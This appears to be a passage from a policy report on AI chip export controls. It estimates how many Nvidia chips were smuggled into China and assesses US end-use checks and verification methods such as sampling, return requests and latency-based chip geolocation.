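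The hardest facts to check are what the chips are doing and where the results go. The same chips can rank videos or train a chatbot, so the recommender exemption depends largely on what the customer reports unless the operator can inspect the customer's software. An operator's records also don't show whether a Singaporean customer later supplied its model to a company in Shenzhen.

BIS's January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China already requires exporters to list the intended remote users from China and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. Licences for foreign data centres could carry the same condition. BIS could then compare different operators' lists and identify a Chinese company renting 700 chips from each of ten operators, even though no single operator would have needed a licence because of those rentals.

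## How many chips have been smuggled?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from traces such as indictments, customs entries and online advertisements, and estimate how much smuggling each represents. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure includes only hardware physically brought into China, not computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

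Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips twice, once from how many left the legal supply chain and once from how many reached users in China.

### From alleged diversions to an estimate

Epoch AI compiled twelve smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations, excluding attempts it knew had failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total, and the size of both is uncertain. The Supermicro entry, 141,000 H100-equivalents, covers all $2.5 billion of servers that the Southeast Asian front company bought, not only the $510 million worth that prosecutors specifically say reached China. The Megaspeed entry, 111,000 H100-equivalents, covers processors that were not accounted for. Reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had found the equivalent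 of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site that nobody visited. Counting only the $510 million from the first case and nothing from the second would reduce the total to about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI adjusts for this by assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers reached China, along with anywhere from none to all of the missing Megaspeed chips. At the midpoints, the database's total falls from 282,000 to about 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the allegations describe is accurate, which lowers the total to roughly 150,000.

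Epoch AI then assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, so it divides the total by 0.25, which gives roughly 610,000. Its Monte Carlo simulation, which uses a range of values for each input instead of the single values in this hand calculation, gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. If investigators found only 10% of the diverted chips, the same 150,000 would imply a total of 1.5 million. If they found 60%, the total would be 250,000, fewer than the number alleged in the database. Epoch AI gives the upper end of its range for the detection rate as 80% in one place and 60% in another.

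Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI based its central value on studies of other crimes, which found detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. But large schemes probably leave more traces than small ones, so investigators might have found a quarter of the schemes and much more than a quarter of the chips. The true total would then be lower than Epoch AI's estimate.

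### Counting sellers in China

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when fewer reporters were counting sellers.

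It used a range of 204 to 12,000 chips a year for sales per seller. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the United States blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. One Chinese company reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of smuggled chips in those months.

Typical values from these ranges would be about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, or 120,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI assumes that such sellers handle 82% of smuggled chips and that users arrange the rest themselves, which raises the year's total to about 145,000. A few very large sellers would push it higher. For the whole period through 2025, the simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

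Reporters spoke to only 25 of the 70 distributors and 11 of the shops. Brokers also sell to one another, so two sellers may report the same chips. Some may advertise chips they have not yet found.

Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion side. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either original range, which makes sense only if the two estimates have different errors. But they share some evidence. Five of the twelve cases appear on both sides, and the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in mid-2025 may include some from the Supermicro case. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the total exceeds 300,000, although its model gives about a 5% chance that it is below 290,000.

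### The earlier estimate for 2024

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Their range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and the low end seems hard to reconcile with their statement that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. In October 2023, they had given a median estimate of 12,500 chips for 2024 if China made a concerted effort. They raised it about elevenfold after news outlets reported orders of hundreds or thousands of chips at a time.

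They also simulated two smuggling routes, which are described in a note published by CNAS, the Washington think tank behind the paper. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers and re-export some of them. The prosecutors' account of the Supermicro case and the allegations against Megaspeed both resemble the second route.

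The estimates of 140,000 and 660,000 are closer than they look, because the first counts chips smuggled in 2024, while the second counts H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, which it converts to 159,000 H100-equivalents. It converts Grunewald and Fist's 140,000 chips to 103,000. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips were H100s or H200s than Grunewald and Fist do, and that fewer were A100s, an older Nvidia model with about a third of an H100's computing power.

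Most of the 660,000 comes from 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips with the computing power of 480,000 H100s. The number of chips rose by two-thirds in a year, but their computing power tripled because about half were B200s or B300s, Nvidia's newer models. Much of the evidence that those models were smuggled became public after Grunewald and Fist published.

ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 falls between the two. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled its count of Chinese sellers on their work. If Grunewald and Fist's assumptions about sellers were wrong, all three estimates would be off in the same direction.

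### The customs gap

Customs records can be used to check smuggling estimates without relying on indictments or interviews. One country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the imports the other country records. Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

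Smuggling could produce such a gap, because a smuggler has reason to mislabel servers in Malaysia to avoid attention, but less reason to do so in China, where owning them is legal. If Malaysian customs officers had not seized the falsely labelled AI servers in October 2026, those servers would have been missing from Malaysia's record of server exports.

The number of chips that $3.2 billion would buy depends on the model. At about $35,000 per H100, the price Greg Lui allegedly paid, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 90,000 H100s. Servers with newer chips cost less for the same computing power. At the Supermicro database entry's average of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent, the gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Both figures are below Epoch AI's total for the two years, which leaves room for chips smuggled through other routes.

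But the gap could also have innocent causes, and several of them need ruling out before anyone treats it as a measure of smuggling.

Two countries' records of their trade with each other can differ even when nobody has lied, most importantly because customs authorities generally record imports by the country where the goods were made and exports by the country where they are supposed to be going. If a factory in Johor sells a server to a Hong Kong trader, who sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. The gap between China's recorded imports from Malaysia and Malaysia's recorded exports to China then grows by the price of the server.

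Malaysia makes enough servers that diversion from there could be significant. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in Johor in 2023. Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there in late 2024, producing up to 5,000 racks a month. Many of these racks could have held ordinary servers that are legal to sell to China.

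Some AI servers were also legal. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US restricted them. If less than a fifth of those chips had been built into servers in Malaysia and sold through another country, they could account for the whole gap.

Goods that pass through a Malaysian free trade zone on their way elsewhere may also be missing from Malaysia's export statistics, even if the shipper declares them honestly. The two countries may classify the same machine differently, for example if one records it as a server and the other as computer parts.

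Differences in valuation are a weaker explanation. Import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't, but this adds only a few per cent, whereas China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. Even if middlemen had doubled the price, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would have become $1.2 billion, leaving $2.6 billion unexplained.

Three checks would help separate these explanations. The first is to include Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore and see how much of the gap remains. The second is to calculate the average value per machine of China's imports, since an eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary one far less. The third is to look at earlier years, because a gap that opened only after the controls began would be much stronger evidence of smuggling than one that had always existed.

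Trade figures elsewhere also show only that goods crossed a border, not where they are now. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. Malaysian data centres may have been stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply that May, or smugglers may have been buying.

The customs method also misses smuggled servers that are mislabeled on both sides of the border or travel through a different country. Importers may now have more reason to mislabel goods in China too, because the Chinese government has discouraged purchases of American AI chips, though reports suggest that officials often ignore smuggled ones.

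### Advertisements, tenders and shipping records

Online advertisements suggest a large market but are a poor measure of its size. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers stated their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards averaged about 400. The total implied stock was about 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

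That number is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate of 140,000 chips for the whole year. The paper reports that buyers waited weeks rather than months for delivery. If sellers replaced their stock every two months, 100,000 chips on sale at any time would mean 600,000 sold in a year. More likely, several brokers were advertising the same chips, or chips they expected to get. The paper describes its data as patchy and probably unreliable.

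Prices also give some indication of how easily chips are smuggled, since a scarce illegal product should be expensive. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than legal ones in the United States, while Epoch AI estimates that they resell for up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A small mark-up would suggest plentiful supply and little risk, but could also reflect weak demand.

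Procurement contracts and shipping records are firmer evidence, but they cover very few chips. Universities and research institutes bought 56 chips through public tenders. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for fewer than 400 H100s. One Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million worth of the chips in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

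Some of the chips in these records went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants, so those shipments may have been legitimate. C4ADS considers its findings almost certainly an undercount, because it included only chips named in the documents and would miss any that smugglers labeled as something else, such as toys.

### The estimates side by side

The table converts every figure to H100-equivalents. It counts an A100 as about a third of an H100, an H200 as one H100, and a B200 as about 2.5 H100s, the ratio that Epoch AI's case figures imply.

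| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, alleged cases before adjustment | Through 2025 | 282,000 | None given |
| Epoch AI, diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
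| Epoch AI, combined | 2024 only | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Grunewald and Fist, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Juniewicz, customs gap with Malaysia | 2024 and 2025 | 90,000 to 180,000 if the whole gap is smuggled AI servers | None given; the innocent explanations could reduce it to near zero |
| Grunewald and Fist, online listings | Stock in December 2024 | 100,000 | None given; probably double-counted |
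| C4ADS, shipping records | 2023 to 2025 | Under 400 | None given; an undercount |

### China's share

Epoch AI calculates that its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in its database equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so that supply is about 1.2 million. Adding the 660,000 gives 1.86 million, of which smuggled chips are 35%. The share would be about 19% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and about 57% at the high end.

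The median share drops to about 23% if China's total includes the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese firms rent abroad.

Grunewald and Fist estimated lower shares, with smuggled chips making up 10% of the computing power China acquired in 2024 for training models (range 1% to 40%) and 6% of the computing power it acquired for running them. They expected the share to grow after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, because the restriction cut off a large legal source of chips.

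The calculation counts the Huawei processors that TSMC unknowingly made as part of China's non-smuggled supply, so this large evasion of the controls lowers the smuggled share. Total leakage is therefore larger than any of these estimates of smuggling.

### What the methods miss

None of these methods involves looking inside Chinese data centres. Researchers have traced American chips in Russia partly because Ukrainian soldiers recovered weapons containing them. Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has a similar reason to help, and that Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments reportedly limit American investigations there.

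Chinese companies that arrange their own smuggling are nearly invisible because they don't advertise or talk to reporters. Investigators may also know about schemes that they have not made public. According to Epoch AI, BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before prosecutors announced charges, and no public count included the case during that time.

Chips can also leave China again. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, from November 2026, identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. Any chips that left this way would still count as smuggled into China, although they add nothing to its computing power. The estimates also don't subtract machines that have broken down or stand idle.

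The Information's allegation about Megaspeed came out after Epoch AI's estimate and involves about 240,000 chips. Outlook India describes them as H100s, H200s and some A100s, so they would amount to nearly 240,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing the existing Megaspeed entry with that number would raise the database total from 282,000 to about 410,000. The estimated total would not have to rise in proportion, because the method already assumes that three-quarters of all diversion was hidden, and a newly exposed case may be part of that hidden share. If several more cases of that size emerged, the assumed detection rate would start to look too high.

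Epoch AI's estimate runs only through the end of 2025. Looser American licensing and the exposure of several large networks may have reduced smuggling in 2026, but the demand remains. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's expected 2026 output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

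## What is an end-use check, and what can it find?

Estimates of smuggling rely on indirect evidence because few outsiders have inspected the chips. The American government's main tool for inspection is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm who has an item and how the buyer is using it. A pre-licence check takes place before officials decide on a licence application. The seller still has the goods, so the visit can show only whether the buyer exists and could plausibly use them. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery, when the official can look for the goods.

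A visit can reveal things that paperwork does not show, such as the unopened boxes of Nvidia equipment that an official reportedly saw at Megaspeed's data centre.

### How a check works

*Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, gives the fullest public description of the procedure. It covers checks from 2022 and 2023 that aimed to stop goods reaching Russia and Belarus, but the steps it describes are BIS's general ones.

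Suppose a Malaysian company has bought 50 AI servers. An analyst at BIS finds the shipment while searching export filings, licences and intelligence reports for high-risk sales. If a supervisor approves a check, the analyst asks the exporter for any licence and its conditions, the export declaration, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice, and a description or photograph of the product.

The analyst then notifies the Malaysian government, the company or both, and the official who will make the visit arranges a date with the American embassy and the host government. That official is usually an export control officer, a BIS employee who works at an embassy or consulate and normally has a law-enforcement background. At the site, the officer compares the machines with the paperwork, checking whether 50 servers of that model are at that address and whether the company is using them as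 it said it would. The officer collects evidence and recommends a rating. The analyst has five days to record the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

A favourable rating means the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations. An unfavourable one means the officer saw signs of a breach, such as diversion or unauthorised use. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, for example because the company refused to cooperate or nobody could find it.

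After an unfavourable rating, the analyst should open an investigative lead, which can grow into a criminal or civil case. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, the analyst should also put the company on an internal watch list, so that licensing officers examine its later applications more closely. The auditors found that analysts opened no lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. They also found that analysts left the companies from 15 of the 94 unverified checks off the watch list, and took 706 days to add one of the others.

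Record-keeping was also poor. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, BIS's case system lacked the supporting records, so supervisors had approved ratings without seeing the evidence. For seven checks, analysts could not find any documents, not even the officer's report. Analysts also chose their targets by searching millions of shipping records by hand, with one looking back 12 months and another five years.

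BIS made 676 of these Russia and Belarus checks in the two years and rated 544 favourable. It cites the nearly 20% with other ratings as evidence that the checks work. The checks do find problems, but the percentage is a poor measure of how common diversion is, because analysts picked shipments that looked risky, and a buyer who deceives the officer will get a favourable rating. The State Department's separate checks on arms exports have the same limitation. Less than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*.

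### When a company or a government refuses

BIS publishes an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm through a check. Exporters can still supply a listed company, but they can no longer use licence exceptions to do so. Before selling it goods that need no licence, they must obtain a signed statement about how it will use them. BIS removes a company once it can complete a satisfactory check.

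In the period that the auditors studied, analysts added companies to the list after only 8 of the 94 unverified checks. In one case a company did not answer the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be receiving the goods. The visiting official recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

A host government can also prevent a check, even if the company is willing. BIS adopted a policy for such cases on 7 October 2022, the day it announced its first broad chip controls. According to Mondaq's summary of a memorandum by Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement, BIS would automatically begin the process of putting a company on the Unverified List if the host government was still preventing a check 60 days after BIS had asked for it. After another 60 days, BIS would begin the same process for the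 Entity List, which is far more damaging.

The results depended on what the host government had to lose. In December 2022 BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the Unverified List after China's commerce ministry allowed checks, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed checks. Russia was already under such heavy sanctions that the threat meant little. The policy also punishes companies for decisions their governments make, and a small data-centre operator may have no influence over its foreign ministry.

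### How many checks, and by whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks covered everything BIS controls, from firearms to laboratory equipment, and the report does not give the number that involved AI chips. An August 2025 law may lead to slightly more detail, because it requires yearly reports to Congress on checks involving companies on the Entity List and a related military list, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

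Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-licence checks. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so it made roughly one pre-licence check for every 560 applications. Until the November 2026 rule, BIS usually received no application for a sale of AI servers to Malaysia or Singapore. Officers can now visit most of these buyers before the servers leave the factory, but a pre-licence check must take place within 14 days of the request.

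Few people make these visits. GAO, Congress's audit office, counted 11 export control officer positions abroad in October 2024 in *Export Controls* (2025), a study of firearms exports. Each officer covers a region, and the one in Dubai was also responsible for Kenya, Mauritius and the Seychelles. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. No officer's region included Brazil, which is now one of the five countries that BIS considers a higher risk for AI chips.

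Export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025, averaging about 140 each, or nearly three a week. Malaysia alone has approved 117 data-centre projects. At that rate, one officer would need most of a year to visit each project once, with no time for any other country or product.

In countries without an officer, BIS sends pairs of agents from the United States on trips of about two weeks, mostly between May and September because the trips depend on the annual budget. These agents know the law but are usually unfamiliar with the country. BIS can also ask diplomats to do the checks, some of whom work for the Commerce Department's trade-promotion service. GAO points out that someone in that service might introduce an American exporter to a distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

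The number of officers is growing, though the published figures are hard to compare. In June 2025, BIS wanted to increase the number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The bureau's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the number from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. It is unclear whether BIS has filled all 25 posts.

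That request is for $450 million, up from $235 million in 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027 Impacting Export Controls Enforcement*. Enforcement funding would rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. Senators seem willing to provide most of the money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 bill summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for BIS, but the House and Senate still have to agree on a final amount.

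Nobody has worked out how many officers or checks would be enough. The inspector general's auditors criticized BIS for checking less than 1% of U.S. exports. BIS reasonably replied that most exports are goods outside its remit, such as farm products. But it also rejected the auditors' recommendation to estimate how many high-risk shipments it should check, calling any such number arbitrary.

### What a random sample can show

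An officer does not have to look at every chip. Suppose a register lists every AI chip in Malaysia by serial number, and 2% of them are missing. The officer picks 100 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. Each has a 98% chance of being there, so the chance that all 100 are there is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%. The officer will find at least one missing chip the other 87% of the time. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and the officer asks for *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

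1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of the chips on a register are missing, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 149 has a 95% chance. Smaller losses are harder to find. If only 0.5% are missing, a sample of 100 detects the loss 39% of the time. A sample of 100 works almost as well for a register of 100,000 chips as for one of 10,000, so sampling suits an agency with few staff.

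The chance of noticing missing chips also depends on how the officer draws the sample. Smugglers usually take whole servers, with eight chips in each. If the 2% went missing this way, an officer who opens 13 servers sees 104 chips but has only a 23% chance of noticing, because the officer has really sampled 13 servers. Asking for one chip from each of 100 servers brings the chance back to 87%.

The sample can also include only items on the register, so it would miss a server that entered Malaysia labelled as computer parts. Malaysia has no such register. BIS used to require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres with a special pre-approved status, but Holland & Knight notes that the November rule abolished that status. BIS would now have to write these requirements into individual licences.

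A chip register goes out of date as staff replace faulty chips, even if no one is smuggling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. If owners did not report such replacements, a sample of 100 registered chips would have a 36% chance of including at least one replaced chip after one year, so one missing serial number would be weak evidence of smuggling.

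Finally, the officer must be able to tell a real chip from a fake one. If smugglers leave a dummy in place of every chip they take, and the officer recognises one dummy in ten, the chance of discovering the 2% loss falls from 87% to 18%. If the officer recognises none, the chance is zero for any sample size.

### The staged inspection

According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the Supermicro indictment, whose allegations remain unproven, the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors came to see them. The alleged conspirators had set out non-working replicas, repackaged with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly met the inspectors and pretended to be an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

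If the account is accurate, the stickers would have matched the exporter's list, and checking more of them would not have helped an inspector. The person best placed to answer the inspector's questions was one of the people with something to hide.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest several precautions. Companies should say in advance who will meet the inspectors, and the inspectors should check those people's credentials on arrival. Inspectors should also look for signs of tampering on the labels and test whether the machines work. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it identify itself with the secret key its maker built into it, which a fake label can't reproduce. This takes longer and requires power and cooling. If the servers are still in a warehouse, the company can say, sometimes truthfully, that it hasn't installed them yet.

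Advance notice is another weakness. The analyst normally tells the company or its government about the visit, and the officer needs an appointment, so a company with something to hide has time to prepare. Even an accurate result holds only for the day of the visit. An officer who visited Gigabyte's Malaysian customer soon after delivery might well have found the rack that later turned up in Shanghai.

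### Other ways to check

Besides having chips report their own location, Avellar and Grunewald review the following methods that BIS could put into use within about a year. The ratings are their own untested judgements of how hard each method is to evade.

| Method | Rating | Main cost | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through shipping documents | Low | Staff time, though software could do much of the reading | Forged papers, and records that stop at the first resale |
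| Site visits | High | Travel and trained inspectors | Staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Medium | Secure cameras and a link that the inspector controls | Faked video |
| Random return requests | High | Secure storage and trained staff at embassies | Replicas, and the lack of a register |
| Customer checks, with audits of them | Medium | Exporters' compliance work | Front companies with clean records |
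| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | Low | Auditors who know the local records | Front companies in a plausible line of business |
| Auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer | Medium | Access to the provider's logs and bills | Customers who divide their work among providers |

"High" seems generous for site visits after the Supermicro case, unless inspectors take the precautions above.

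In **document tracing**, an auditor takes a random sample of chips and compares the licence, export declaration and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. This can catch an American company selling directly to a prohibited customer. But many of the known schemes went through foreign resellers and forwarders, whose records an American auditor cannot easily demand.

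**Video inspection** can use fixed cameras, or an employee can carry a camera around the building while the inspector gives directions. Someone could replace the live video with generated video. Inspectors can make this harder by making unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. They can also require cameras with built-in identity certificates and place fixed cameras so that each is in view of another. The tamper-proof cameras that nuclear inspectors use would be ideal, but they are not for sale.

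Under a proposed system of **random return requests**, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier. Staff would examine the chip and send it back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so a few more removals should be manageable, and BIS could lend replacements while the chips are away.

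A smuggler could still fly a chip back in time to meet the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. But a smuggler who has sold thousands of chips to different buyers would have to find the one that BIS asked for and persuade its new owner to lend it for a few days, which would be hard to do repeatedly. Sending a replica would be easier, so the embassy staff would need to test the chip and not just read its label. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

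**Customer checks** would go beyond the forms exporters collect now. For high-risk sales, the exporter would record the buyer's owners, executives, sites and intended use, and compare the names with American blacklists. Auditors would later confirm that it had done so. Screening software can trace ownership through several layers of companies, but only where its data covers them. The proposed records would not include the source of the payment, although payments were among the clearest warning signs in the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases.

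**Usage audits** would add up each customer's computing work. For each job, the cloud company would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the running time, and it would report the totals twice a year. A running total would expose a Chinese company that stays under BIS's capacity limit by renting 700 H100s all year. If cloud companies pooled their totals, as banks share signs of fraud, BIS could also see a customer that had spread its work among several providers.

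### Private auditors

BIS, the exporter or a private auditor could carry out most of these checks. Avellar and Grunewald favour a larger role for private auditors accredited by BIS, because even a much bigger budget would not give BIS enough staff. No such accreditation existed when they wrote. Licences could require exporters to hire the auditors, which would move much of the cost from taxpayers to the companies that profit from the sales.

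Auditors may hesitate to fail the companies that pay them, and a company might choose a lenient auditor, like the "friendly" one in the Supermicro allegations. BIS could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself and sending its officers to repeat a few audits without warning. It would also need to be willing to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### What a host government can add

An American officer abroad has no power to enter a building, demand documents or take anything away. BIS detained goods 705 times and seized them 232 times in fiscal 2025, but an officer who finds a row of dummy servers in Southeast Asia can only write a report. Local customs officers can hold the machines, as Malaysia's did at Kuala Lumpur airport. The host government can also decide whether the visit happens. Its own inspectors may have the legal power to arrive unannounced, which would make an inspection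 much harder to stage. They are also more likely to notice when someone falsely claims to work for a local law firm.

Shared records would help at least as much as joint visits. The United States has exporters' filings and will soon have licence applications for most sales to the five countries. Malaysia has import declarations, company registers and data on electricity use. Neither set is complete, but together they would come close to the register needed for sampling. Both sides have to share, and Singapore says it received little help when it asked for American records.

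Inspectors could also use the combined records to decide where to look for undeclared chips. Even a perfect count at every registered data centre in Malaysia would miss any chips in an unregistered warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme because they mostly visited facilities that governments had declared. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each country.

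BIS says that recent American trade agreements require several countries to align their controls and coordinate on enforcement. Its annual report does not say whether those countries must allow visits, or how quickly.

### Whose law is the officer enforcing?

Host governments have good reasons to be wary of these checks. The visiting officer enforces an American law that the host's parliament never passed, and that Singapore, for one, has said it need not enforce. A check can expose floor plans, customer names and inventories to a foreign government. A return request goes further, because a private company is told to hand its property to a foreign embassy within two days. The checks are also one-sided, since Malaysian inspectors do not visit American data centres. And China may see a government that accompanies American officers as siding with Washington.

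The United States replies that buyers agree to these conditions when they choose American technology, and that the officer visits with the host's permission. This argument has some force, because a company that promised not to resell a server has little reason to object when someone checks whether it kept the promise. But buyers have little choice when no other supplier can offer comparable chips in quantity.

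A host government could also do the checks itself and send Washington the results, which would keep foreign officers off its territory. Washington would then have to trust an inspection it did not witness. The Toshiba Machine case gives reason for doubt, because Japan at first believed the company. Joint visits are a compromise, with local officials in charge and an American there to examine the machines.

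BIS has warned countries that tolerate evasion, which makes it harder for governments to refuse end-use checks. A government that kept American officers out of its data centres would struggle to show that it does not tolerate evasion.

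## Can a chip prove where it is?

A chip can identify itself with its built-in secret key, either to an inspector on site or over the internet to a computer in another city. The time the answer takes also gives a maximum distance between the chip and that computer. The remote check requires no visit to the building and costs almost nothing to repeat, so it can run every day.

### From reply time to distance

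The request comes from a landmark server, a computer whose operator knows its exact location. The server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new, a smuggler cannot have recorded the answer beforehand.

Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so:

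maximum distance in km = round-trip time in ms × 200 ÷ 2

A reply after 5 ms puts the chip within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 26 ms to reply to a Singapore server. If a chip that should be in Johor replies to that server in 5 ms, it can't be in Shenzhen.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence. A 30 ms reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen, or from one in Johor if the network is congested or the cable takes a detour. The server can repeat the request and keep the fastest reply, since congestion only adds time. A chip that never replies quickly needs a closer look, but its owner may have done nothing wrong.

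Officials must also decide how slow a reply to accept. If they accept only the fastest possible reply, chips that are where they should be will fail the test when networks are busy. But each extra millisecond allowed lets a smuggled chip be about 100 km farther away, Rajaraman and colleagues calculate. This matters little around Singapore, because the nearest sizeable Chinese city, Sanya on the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, and even a limit of 15 ms would exclude it. In Hanoi the limit would have to be about 3 ms, because the Chinese city of Nanning is only some 330 km away.

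### What exists now

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary location check for Nvidia's H100. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmark servers. The upper figure is roughly the price of 46 eight-chip H100 servers. A firmware update could add the check to chips already in use, but only if their owners install it, and the owners of smuggled chips have no reason to.

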